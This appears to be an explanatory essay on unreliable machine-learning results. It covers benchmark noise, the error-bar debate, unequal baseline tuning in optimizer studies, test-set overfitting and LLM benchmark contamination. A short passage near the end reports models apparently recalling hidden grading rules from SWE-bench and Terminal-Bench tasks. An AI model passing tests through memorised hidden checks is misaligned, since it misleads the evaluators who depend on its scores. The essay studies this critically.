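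Over ten runs, the DeepSeek model averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. (The paper's text gives a range of 5 to 15 points across models, but its results rarely show more than 7.) The OpenRS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10–15%, averaged between 28.9% and 31.3%, not a significant improvement. Of the reinforcement-learning methods applied to the DeepSeek model, only DeepScaleR, at 37.0%, made robust gains across the benchmarks.

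The figure of 4.8 points understates the uncertainty because ten runs on the same 30 problems show only how much the answers vary between runs. For a score of 28.7% on 30 questions, the formula gives a standard error of 8.3 points. Subtracting the square of 4.8 from the square of 8.3 and taking the square root leaves about 6.7 points due to the choice of questions. Rerunning the same problems cannot reduce that part, but pairing, which compares models on the same questions, can.

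Hochlehnert and colleagues are too harsh in one respect. They illustrate their conclusion by showing that the new methods' averages lie within the spread of the DeepSeek model's single runs, but an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as one run. STILL-3, another of the retested models, averaged 34.7% on AIME'24, 6 points above the DeepSeek model. That lead is about 2.6 standard errors if one counts only the random variation in the answers, which is hard to dismiss as noise. The choice of dataset, however, mattered more than the choice of seed. On AIME'25, the next year's problems, STILL-3's lead shrank to 1.7 points, well within the noise. A method called LIMR, applied to a different model, raised the score on AIME'24 from 20.7% to 30.7%, but on AIME'25 the score fell from 8.7% to 7.8%.

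Large gains held up in the retest. OpenThinker, a model trained on worked solutions from a stronger one, scored 30.5% on AIME'24 and 26.0% on AIME'25. Its baseline, an ordinary model, scored 12.3% and 7.3%.

### Recht's case against error bars

Ben Recht, who helped write the alchemy speech, disagrees with the many people who would conclude that papers should report error bars, which are marks or ranges that show the uncertainty of a score. In *standard error of what now* (2025), he attacks the checklist that researchers must attach to every NeurIPS submission. In 2021 it contained a single question about error bars, which Recht finds reasonable because it is good to know whether a result is stable across seeds. The organisers added a reference to statistical significance in 2023 and a long paragraph on calculating and labelling error bars in 2024. The checklist attached to *Learning the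 Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) still has nearly the same wording.

Recht understands why regulators require statistical tests before they approve a drug, but says nobody has explained how requiring them improves conference papers. If a benchmark has only a few dozen questions, he would rather read the answers than calculate a standard error, and he finds a machine that solves even one very hard problem interesting whatever its average score. He also argues that the field's big ideas of the past fifteen years, such as larger networks and the attention mechanism in language models, came from people following hunches.

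A week later, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2025) asked in *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* why some researchers were so dismissive of reporting uncertainty. An anonymous commenter replied that significance testing had stifled every field that adopted it. The commenter argued that there is no point in testing whether two different models are equal, because they never exactly are. The commenter added that systematic errors, which push a result in the same direction every time the experiment is repeated, usually matter more than sampling errors, and that precise figures for sampling error only create a show of rigour. Recht agreed with all of this, and believes that machine learning would have built nothing if it had followed the advice of classical statistics.

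Recht would instead require open code, data and models. Authors completing the NeurIPS checklist are asked for the assumptions behind their error bars but may withhold their code, which he blames on the conference's dependence on large companies. If the code is available, a sceptic can run the method and decide whether to adopt it. Recht's requirement would make the frictionless reproducibility that Donoho praises a condition of publication.

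The retests of reasoning models support Recht on systematic errors. The same model's score on AIME'24 differed by up to 8 points depending on which group of computers ran it, and repeated runs on one group would not have revealed this. But statistics are needed to tell a systematic error from chance. Hochlehnert and colleagues also report that one model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another, averaged over three runs each. Since that model's runs vary by about 3 points, the gap is 1.7 standard errors and could be due to chance.

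The evidence that testing would have stifled the field is weaker. In simulations, Bouthillier and colleagues found that the significance test they recommend missed only about 30% of real improvements, with false alarms at about 5%. A strict rule that accepted a method only if its average lead over 50 runs matched a typical published improvement missed about 90%. A field that used that rule would reject many good ideas, but because of the crude threshold rather than testing itself. Testing before publication also leaves researchers free to try hunches.

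### Large gains and small ones

Hullman does not think significance testing is the answer either. She objects that papers claim more than their evidence supports. A group that wrote "we found a couple of settings in which our method did better" would need little statistical support, but papers usually imply that the new method is superior in general and should replace the old one. She argues that anyone who rejects error bars should offer another way to match claims to the evidence. She grants that cherry-picked results are more likely to be discovered in machine learning than in social science, because other researchers try to repeat the work.

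Gelman took a position between them in the comments on her post. He called the NeurIPS checklist absurdly detailed and its advice on error bars bad, but he did not think a bad checklist made statistics "a bunch of arbitrary rules", as Recht had called it. He thinks language models will keep succeeding without new statistical theory but could still benefit from it. He values preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the data, but would not make it compulsory. *The Worst of Both Worlds*, a 2022 paper that he and Hullman wrote with others, had already warned of the risks of misdiagnosing where errors come from.

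Considering how large a claimed gain is and whether anyone will build on it resolves much of the disagreement. *Predictable Noise in LLM Benchmarks* (2025), a set of notes on a lecture by Sida Wang, contrasts two cases. When deep learning did 10% better on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labeled pictures, nobody doubted that the improvement was real. A gain of 2.5% on HumanEval, about four problems, is not statistically significant. Recht's argument works well for gains like the one on ImageNet, because thousands of people adopt such a method, try it on their own data and find out whether it works. A p-value in the original paper would have added little.

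Most papers claim much less, and few outsiders will pay for a full rerun. Unless someone adopts the leaf group's gate, nobody will discover that it does nothing, and the 0.6 points will stay in the literature as a small success. For claims like this, error bars are often readers' only check, and Hullman's demand is the stronger argument.

These checks also differ in how much computation they need. Calculating the standard error over test questions requires no further model runs, because the group already has the answers, and publishing which questions each model got right lets anyone make a paired comparison. Training a model ten times takes ten times as much computation as training it once, which is trivial for the leaf network but infeasible for the largest language models. A blanket rule that treats these cases alike deserves some of Recht's scorn. Open code and error bars are also more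 useful together than alone, since Hochlehnert and colleagues could measure the noise in other groups' results only because those groups had released their models.

Neither error bars nor a rerun can reveal unequal tuning. More photographs and more seeds would only make the leaf group more confident in a gap that the tuning had created.

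## Improvements retested with equal tuning

Unequal tuning can make a useless method look good without any dishonesty. Suppose that the leaf group's gate does nothing, and that the network scores 90.6% with a learning rate of 0.01 and 91.2% with 0.003, with or without the gate. The baseline's score comes from an older paper that used 0.01. The group's first runs with the gate disappoint, so it tries other learning rates over several weeks, finds that 0.003 works better and publishes 91.2%. It has no particular reason to put the same effort into tuning the baseline.

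Running both methods at the same settings often favours the new method, because the group picked those settings while watching the gated network's results. In a retest with equal tuning, the retesters search for the best settings for each method separately. They give both methods the same data and computing budget, try about as many settings for each, and choose between settings using examples kept apart from the test set. They compare the test scores only after making these choices. If the gate is useless, the gated network's lead should disappear.

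Unequal tuning often comes from copying baseline scores from earlier papers. Hayler, Flöge and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning*, describe this practice in research on predictions from databases of linked tables, such as a shop's customers and orders. Two popular methods, RelGNN and RelGT, changed the design of an older neural network. Their developers tuned the new versions but compared them with published scores for the untuned older network, although the same search would have worked for it. Hayler and colleagues admit to copying baseline scores in a recent paper of their own. In a related benchmark, they found that a standard method did no better than chance because a bug gave it only missing values at test time.

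Their remedy is software that takes the tuning out of the inventors' hands. A researcher submits a method with a list of permitted settings, and the program chooses which to try and which version to score. (Their own model currently ranks first on it.)

### Ten rivals to AdamW

Optimizers have been through several rounds of retesting. An optimizer is the rule that decides how to change each parameter during training. After every batch of examples, a program calculates the gradient, which tells how quickly the error would rise if a given parameter increased. The simplest optimizer multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameter. AdamW, long the standard choice for language models, uses a more elaborate rule:

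w ← w − η·m/√(v + ε) − ηλw

Here w is the parameter, η the learning rate, m a running average of recent gradients, v a running average of their squares, and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by the square root keeps large gradients from causing huge steps. The last term, called weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, and λ sets how strongly. AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, whereas newer "matrix-based" optimizers such as Muon and Soap adjust a layer's parameters together, as a grid of numbers.

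A better optimizer could save a lot of money. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, made up over 95% of the cost of training DeepSeek V3. Papers had claimed speedups over AdamW of 1.4 times for Soap and 2 times for Muon, Sophia, MARS and several others. A 2-times speedup means AdamW needs twice as much text to reach the same loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text.

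*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such optimizers against AdamW. At least seven earlier papers had used a training recipe published with GPT-3 in 2020 for their AdamW baseline. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimizer could therefore appear to double training speed when compared with the untuned recipe, without being any better than a well-tuned AdamW.

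Their own tuning had three phases. In the first, they listed values to try for each hyperparameter (AdamW has eight). They varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change lowered the loss by that much. They did this for every optimizer in six settings, with models of 130, 300 and 520 million parameters and different amounts of text. In one search for AdamW, a longer warm-up (the period in which the learning rate climbs to its full value) cut the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and halving the batch size cut it to 3.263.

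Those small changes matter because loss falls very slowly as computation increases. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of thumb. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation, then a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 0.02/0.05 = 40% in computation. By this rule, the two adjustments to AdamW, which together lowered the loss by about 1%, were equivalent to saving roughly a fifth of the computation. A slightly under-tuned baseline can therefore make a new optimizer look considerably faster than it is.

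In the second phase, Wen and colleagues identified the hyperparameters whose best values change with model size or the amount of text, and retuned only those for six more combinations of the two. In the third, they fitted a formula to the twelve results and used it to predict good hyperparameters for a model with 1.2 billion parameters, because a full search for every optimizer would have taken too much compute. They ran the full search at that size only for AdamW, and the predicted hyperparameters gave a loss within 0.003 of the best one the search found.

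To measure a speedup, they fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against the amount of training text and used it to estimate how much text AdamW would need to match a rival's loss. If Muon reaches a certain loss after 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and AdamW would need 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

No optimizer gave a speedup above 1.4. The matrix-based ones gave about 1.3 on models up to 520 million parameters, and the others averaged less than 1.2. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup of Muon and Soap fell to about 1.1, which saves roughly 9% of the training text. This speedup did not carry over to ordinary tests of reading and common sense, where the AdamW model averaged 67.2% over ten benchmarks and the Muon model 67.0%. Wen and colleagues predicted from the trend that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the usual amount of text,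 about 20 tokens per parameter.

The retest also found a fault that equal tuning would not have caught. Sophia's inventors had tuned the learning rate of their AdamW baseline properly, but their software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW work best at an unusually low learning rate. With fully shuffled text, Sophia gave no significant speedup on models below 500 million parameters.

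### A second benchmark with a different winner

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) ran a similar comparison at about the same time. For *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, they trained 2,900 models with between 124 and 720 million parameters, using about 30,000 hours of processor time. Both studies found that some newer optimizers beat AdamW, but that Sophia was disappointing. They also found that the ranking changes with the length of training, and that a poor choice of weight decay or learning rate can reverse it.

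The two studies disagree about which optimizer is best. Semenov and colleagues ranked AdEMAMix and MARS well ahead of the rest on their largest ordinary models. Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, and they found that MARS trailed the matrix-based optimizers. As the amount of training text increased, Soap's lead over AdamW grew in one study, but in the other AdamW caught up and eventually overtook it.

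Differences in tuning may explain part of this. Wen and colleagues searched for new settings at several training lengths, whereas Semenov and colleagues generally tuned at one length and kept those settings for longer runs. Semenov and colleagues also show that results depend heavily on the defaults that come with researchers' software. In a setup close to that of the original Soap paper, AdamW outperformed Soap after they let the learning rate fall further by the end of training, increased the weight decay and removed an extra term from the loss.

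Two careful groups tried to compare optimizers fairly and got different rankings. They agreed that tuning can matter more than the choice of optimizer, and that conclusion is much better supported than either ranking.

### A retest of the retest

Qiu and colleagues suspected that the speedup shrank because of a tuning error. Researchers can't search thoroughly for the best settings at the largest sizes, so they tune a small model and use some rule to adapt its settings to larger ones. A rule that suits AdamW may not suit Muon. Qiu and colleagues worked out how each optimizer's learning rate should change with the width of a network (the number of values that each layer passes on), and found by experiment that the weight decay per step should be inversely proportional to width.

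With these rules, Muon, Soap and a related optimizer called Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When Qiu and colleagues instead scaled Muon by a rule that works well for AdamW, it was less than 1.1 times as fast as AdamW on the largest model. They also tried halving and doubling the predicted settings for all four optimizers on the larger models, but neither change improved the results.

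Their explanation is consistent with the earlier study, in which Wen and colleagues retuned AdamW's weight decay as the models grew but retuned only the learning rate for Muon. The study that exposed the undertuning of AdamW may therefore have undertuned Muon. This remains an inference, since the two groups used different data and batch sizes. But *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) also put Muon's advantage at 1.4 to 1.7 times, roughly constant across most training lengths. That paper promotes a different optimizer, so there was little incentive to exaggerate Muon's advantage.

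Some of the original group have since reached a similar view. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to weight decay. During training, the parameters of a layer settle at an overall size that depends on the weight decay, and this size determines how much each update changes the layer's behaviour. The paper's method, Hyperball, drops weight decay and fixes the overall size of both the parameters and the updates. Combined with Muon, it gave a speedup of 20–30% over versions with weight decay on models up to 1.2 billion parameters. The group wrote in a blog post that it had been looking for a way to preserve the speedups since its first study found them shrinking. Because Hyperball is a new method promoted by its inventors, it deserves the same independent retest as the others.

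Some developers of very large models have adopted Muon. Moonshot used a variant for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and DeepSeek says it used Muon in V4 for faster convergence and greater stability. Muon may suit large developers because they train on big batches of text, and *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon handles big batches better than AdamW. Adoption is some evidence against the prediction that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion parameters, but it doesn't replace a comparison with an equally tuned AdamW at that scale.

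Equal tuning makes a comparison of optimizers fair on the chosen measure, but pretraining loss may not be the right measure for deciding which optimizer to use. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared two optimizers, Muon and AdamW, across nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 runs of fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model trains further on a narrower task. Muon reached a lower pretraining loss with every amount of text. After fine-tuning, AdamW models gave the better combination of learning the new task and remembering the old material, provided that pretraining had used enough text. For one set of mathematics questions, this took 320 tokens per parameter on the smallest models but only 10 on the largest, which had 600 million parameters. At the common choice of 20 tokens per parameter, AdamW would already be ahead on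 the largest models.

### Reasoning and factuality

Retests of methods that improve an already trained language model have produced less favorable results, though they have also been less thorough. Hochlehnert and colleagues, whose measurements of noise undermined many claimed gains in mathematical reasoning, tested released models without retraining them. They tuned the answering settings, such as how much randomness to allow, separately for each model and scored all the models with the same program. This makes the testing fair, but the models may still have had very different amounts of training.

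Their results show how much a reported improvement depends on the baseline a paper picks. Oat-Zero, a reinforcement-learning method, raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model called Qwen2.5-Math from 64.3% to 79.4% on a set of 500 problems. That gain is far too large to be noise, but the result was still slightly worse than the best available alternative, a version of the same model that Qwen's developers had already trained to follow instructions and released, which scored 82.9%. Another method, Open Reasoner Zero, did beat the instruction-trained version of a related model, scoring 83.9% against 77.1%.

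*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) retested five methods meant to make language models state fewer falsehoods. The original papers had used different models, data and judges, so their gains were not comparable. Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each method in its original setup and could not fully reproduce any of the original results. They then applied all five to the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, the unmodified model answered 41.6% correctly. Three of the methods left that score within two percentage points, and the other two lowered it to 23.1% and 17.0%.

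On longer answers, only two improvements were statistically significant. One came from a method called FAITH, whose biographies had shrunk to a sentence containing less than one claim on average. The other, from a method called FactGRPO, was a gain of 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. The training rewards help explain the poor results. FactGRPO's reward credits any claim that the evidence supports, so a model can increase its reward by adding true statements that are irrelevant to the question.

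This retest is weaker evidence than the optimizer studies. Amatya and colleagues took the hyperparameters from each original paper and applied them to a model they had not been chosen for, which is the kind of blind transfer that Wen and colleagues warn against. They trained each method once and, in FactGRPO's original setup, ran only a tenth of the published training. The FactAlign model released by the method's inventors beat its baseline by 2.7 points, but the retesters' own version, trained without part of the original data, fell 2.6 points below its baseline. The scoring was also fragile, since checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered the share of supported claims by about twenty points for the methods that answered at length, far more than those methods differed from one another. The study gives good reason to distrust the published comparisons, but it does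 not show that the methods cannot work.

### Bad practice or self-correction

Earlier retests had reached similar conclusions. In 2017 Gábor Melis and colleagues tuned several language-model designs with the same automated search, and a standard design from the 1990s beat newer, supposedly better ones. That year Mario Lucic and colleagues found that competing image generators reached similar scores once each had enough tuning. Peter Henderson and colleagues showed that which reinforcement-learning algorithm appeared best could depend on hyperparameters, random seeds or the choice of code for the baseline.

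These cases don't give a failure rate for the field, because retesters choose claims that are prominent, surprising or suspicious. An optimizer said to halve the cost of training is an obvious target, and a claim that large can shrink a lot when retested. To estimate how many published improvements are real, someone would have to pick papers at random and put each through the same expensive retesting. The retests also don't show that most of the improvements they examined were imaginary. Matrix-based optimizers do appear to beat AdamW at pretraining, at least on small and medium-sized models, and researchers now mainly disagree about whether the advantage is nearer 10% or 40%.

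Critics find it damaging that the inflated claims were published so easily. Reviewers accepted several papers that reported doubling a baseline's speed, when changing one number in the baseline would have done the same. A 2021 study by Schmidt and others, which Wen and colleagues cite, had already found that unequal tuning could account for most of the speedups claimed for the optimizers of that time. Four years later, Wen and colleagues still called fair tuning "not the norm, but rather the exception".

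Defenders can cite the response to this criticism. Wen and colleagues presented their paper at ICLR, one of the field's leading conferences, in 2026, so the field does reward this kind of work. Within fourteen months of the paper's first appearance, other researchers had disputed the size of the correction, identified a probable cause, proposed a fix and found that the advantage might not last through fine-tuning. Open code and detailed experiment records made this follow-up work much easier, which supports Donoho's case for frictionless reproducibility.

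Both accounts are right about different things. The field is good at correcting a claim that many people care about and can test on small models. It has been much worse at correcting the habit that produces such claims, since the retests of 2017, 2021 and 2025 all found the same fault. Retesting everything after publication is too expensive, but inventors can tune the baseline themselves before they publish. The original Soap paper was one of the few that gave AdamW its own search, and it claimed a speedup of only 1.4 times. Of the claims that Wen and colleagues examined, this one came closest to what the retest found.

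## New test sets and the question of false progress

Equal tuning makes a comparison fair, but adaptive overfitting may still inflate both methods' scores. If thousands of groups build on whatever did best on the same test set of leaf photographs, some of the changes they keep will help only with those photographs, perhaps because most of the maples in them lie on a grey table. If enough of these changes accumulate, the best reported scores can rise for years while networks get no better at identifying trees, and much of the field's apparent progress would be false.

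The way machine-learning researchers use test sets could easily have produced false progress. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that statisticians recommend locking a test set away, but machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships, and the researchers behind each paper probably looked at many scores they never published.

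### How far a test set can mislead

Suppose that researchers fix k models before anyone sees a score, and then test them all on the same n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the k scores lies within

√(ln(2k/δ)/2n)

of the model's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar examples. For 1,000 models, 10,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, this comes to √(ln 40,000/20,000) = 0.023, or 2.3 points. For a single model it is 1.4 points, and for a million models only 3.0, because the number of models enters through its logarithm. A test set used in this way hardly wears out.

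In practice, researchers choose their next model after seeing how the last one did, so their models depend on the test set and the formula no longer applies. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Hardt and Ben Recht, describes the guarantee in this case as exponentially worse in k. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) explain in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the worst possible error now grows like √(k/n). For the same 1,000 models and 10,000 photographs, that is about 32 points, ignoring constants. A network that scores 91% is then guaranteed to be right only at least 59% of the time, which is useless as a guarantee.

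An attacker can exploit this without looking at any of the pictures. In a simpler test with two possible answers, oak or not oak, the attacker submits 1,000 lists of random guesses for the 10,000 photographs. Each list scores 50%, give or take about half a percentage point, and the attacker discards those that score below 50%. The remaining 500 or so average about 50.4% by luck. The attacker then takes a majority vote among them for each photograph. This combines their small advantages, so the resulting list scores about 57%. On new photographs the same procedure would score about 50%, because the attacker has learned nothing about oaks. A researcher who tries many small variations, keeps the ones that score slightly higher and combines them unintentionally does something similar.

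In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) published a method for safely reusing a test set. Methods of this kind add a little random noise to the scores, which lowers the worst case in the example from 32 points to about 6. But most organisers kept releasing scores without noise, so only an experiment could show how much overfitting had occurred.

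### Rebuilding ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The best-known experiment comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new pictures from the same large collection, and two of the researchers did the labeling that students had done for the originals. For ImageNet, which sorts pictures into 1,000 classes, they took 10,000 pictures uploaded to the photo site Flickr at about the same time as the originals and paid online workers to check the labels. They then ran a decade's worth of published models on the old and new pictures.

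Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, a loss equal to about five years of progress on ImageNet. But the ranking of the models barely changed. The leading CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5% and stayed first. On ImageNet the leader slipped to third, while AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep-learning boom, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed 64th. For each point models gained on the old pictures, they gained an average of 1.1 points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

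Adaptive overfitting should have shrunk the later models' advantage on the new pictures, because those models had more opportunity to adapt to the old ones. Their advantage grew instead, but this does not prove that they generalise better, since a model near 100% accuracy has little room to fall. The best CIFAR-10 model made nearly three times as many errors on the new pictures as on the old (4.5% against 1.6%), while one of the weakest made less than twice as many (26.9% against 14.4%). Both results roughly fit the new pictures being somewhat harder for every model.

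Recht and colleagues favoured that explanation. Luck in drawing 10,000 pictures could change accuracy by only about one point, but they found that it changed far more when they varied how the pictures were selected. They measured how clear a picture was by the share of workers who selected it when asked for, say, goldfish. On the main new test set, which matched the old one on this measure, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points. It fell by only 3.2 points on a set of pictures that at least 70% of the workers had selected, and rose by 2.1 on a set of the most frequently selected pictures. All three sets came from Flickr and had correct labels.

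That left a puzzle, because the main set supposedly matched the original. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to the matching itself. Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so the measured share was noisy. Some fairly unclear pictures from Flickr got a high share by luck and entered the new test set as matches for clear ones. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture, the average share was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained, plus or minus 1.5.

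Their correction also limits a possibility that Recht and colleagues had left open, that every model had overfitted by the same amount. Uniform overfitting would not change the models' ranking, but it and any other differences between the two sets could together account for only those few unexplained points.

The blog post *train test split* (2025) is less optimistic and treats the drops as a loss of external validity. It suggests that benchmarks may overstate real performance even more than the retests indicate, partly because researchers do not publish their failures. According to the post, Recht would reserve the term "adaptive overfitting" for drops on new examples from the same source, and calls it "contextual" overfitting when the new data are different. Under either name, anyone who relied on the old accuracy figure was misled, but a researcher who used the benchmark to choose between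 two designs with clearly different scores would usually have chosen the better one.

### Thousands of entries on Kaggle

A rebuilt test set always differs a little from the original. Competitions on the website Kaggle avoid this problem because the organisers normally split the test examples at random into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, and scores on the private part decide the winner after the deadline. Since competitors can tune only to the public part, the gap between the two scores directly measures adaptive overfitting.

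*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions. In the four largest that used plain accuracy, one of which drew 35,000 submissions, the two scores rose together. Even in the top tenth of submissions, the gap was about one point. Across all 34 accuracy competitions, the average gap was mostly within two points and favoured the private part about as often as the public one. Five competitions had larger gaps, but all five had unusual data. For instance, one had a public test set of only 90 examples, and another used brain recordings from seven people.

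A stricter statistical check found more gaps than chance would produce, especially among the best submissions. Mild overfitting therefore probably occurred, but it was too small to affect the contests' conclusions. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting, whereas AIME'24, on which several groups claimed progress in reasoning, has 30.

### Why the worst case did not happen

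Nobody has settled why practice turned out so much better than the theory guaranteed. One likely reason is that the models researchers submit are very different from the attacker's random guesses. Researchers train similar networks on the same training data, and a change that raises the score usually does so because it helps with pictures in general. The networks also make many of the same mistakes. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) argue in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that this similarity protects the test set, because a thousand networks that agree on most photographs give researchers far fewer than a thousand separate chances to get lucky.

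Researchers also pay little attention to most scores, and usually build on a result only if it clearly beats the record. Avrim Blum and Hardt had proved that a leaderboard is much harder to overfit if it reports only clear improvements, so this habit may have limited overfitting without researchers knowing it.

Having many classes also makes a test set harder to overfit. A random guess on ImageNet is right only once in a thousand tries, so someone trying to exploit the test scores learns much less from each submission. When Feldman and colleagues deliberately tried to overfit ImageNet's test set, starting from a good model's predictions, their best method gained about 3 points from 5,000 submissions. But the number of classes cannot be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10 has only ten and its ranking of models also held up on a new test set.

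### Language models that have seen the test

Language models learn from huge amounts of text copied from the web, which may include test questions and their answers. This contamination is a much greater risk than it was with ImageNet, where researchers knew which pictures their networks had been trained on. A model can memorise the answers in a single training run, so contamination can spoil a test without thousands of submissions.

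The closest equivalent of the ImageNet retest concerns GSM8k, a standard set of school mathematics problems. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style without help from language models. They matched the new problems to the old ones in number of steps and size of answers, then tested both sets on people. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Others solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones in 15 minutes, so the new set was if anything slightly easier.

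Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families showed consistent losses. Models that were more likely to generate the old problems also tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests that they had memorised some of those problems. But the leading models of the time lost almost nothing, and even Phi-2, which fell by 6%, solved over half of the new problems. Contamination had raised some scores but was not the main reason for them.

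Estimates of benchmark contamination depend heavily on the detection method. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) collects published estimates ranging from 16% of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, for one model to 91.8% for some multilingual tests. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), a search for matching text flagged 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions, but a probe of what six models could recall flagged 72.5% on average. The matching text raised scores by only an estimated 3 to 5 points. Asking 100 of the questions more indirectly lowered the models' scores by 7 points on average, though indirect questions may simply be harder.

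Contamination has shortened the useful life of benchmarks. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, in August 2024. The company stopped reporting scores on it 18 months later and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). For each problem, a GPT-5 model prompted three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns to elicit memorized material. All three reproduced the original solution or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. This proves that the models had been exposed to those tasks, but does not show how much this raised their scores.

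Engineers also examined 138 problems that an older model had often failed. They judged 82 of these (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark, so badly specified or tested that even a very capable solver would struggle. A model that solved all the other problems in the benchmark would score about 84%, and the record was already 80.9%. Further gains would depend increasingly on knowing what the hidden tests required. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called "edit_only", which the task did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed prior knowledge of the option.

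### The evidence from late 2026

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) provides the most direct evidence of contamination. The researchers studied four base models, which have had pretraining but not the further training that turns them into assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it continue writing after its answer. They counted a test question as leaked only if it was absent from the input and the model wrote it out in full, with any options and the correct answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, including the misspelling "examble", and 80% of GSM8k. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8k.

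When the researchers counted every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first place to last among the four models. DeepSeek's model and one from Tencent each lost no more than 1.5 points. The penalty is too harsh to measure ERNIE's ability, because it assumes the model could not have solved any leaked question without memorising it. On GSM8k, ERNIE answered about 86% of the unleaked questions correctly, against 91% of all questions. Much of its GSM8k score may reflect real ability, unless the model had also memorised questions it did not write out. The published ranking of the four models is therefore unreliable, but the corrected ranking may also be wrong.

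New tasks help only for a while. Epoch AI notes that the developers of DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, wrote its problems from scratch, which limits contamination. A later benchmark, MaxxBench, makes small changes to 89 of these tasks. On the changed versions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops may mean that model developers had tuned their models to the original tasks, or that the changes made the tasks harder. As with ImageNet, it would be a mistake to overlook the second possibility.

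It is harder to find an innocent explanation when a model seems to remember hidden grading rules. One task in Terminal-Bench, another test of AI agents, is to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check but that aren't in the task description. During ordinary attempts, an automated judge found that the model appeared to know hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for the previous Kimi model.

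### Private entries on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena uses questions from the public to keep its test fresh. Anyone can type one in, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data from two million of these contests and found that the organisers let some companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

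This is the same best-of-ten problem, on a leaderboard the whole industry follows. To measure its effect, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. The copies were rated 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would be rated about 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model were rated 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

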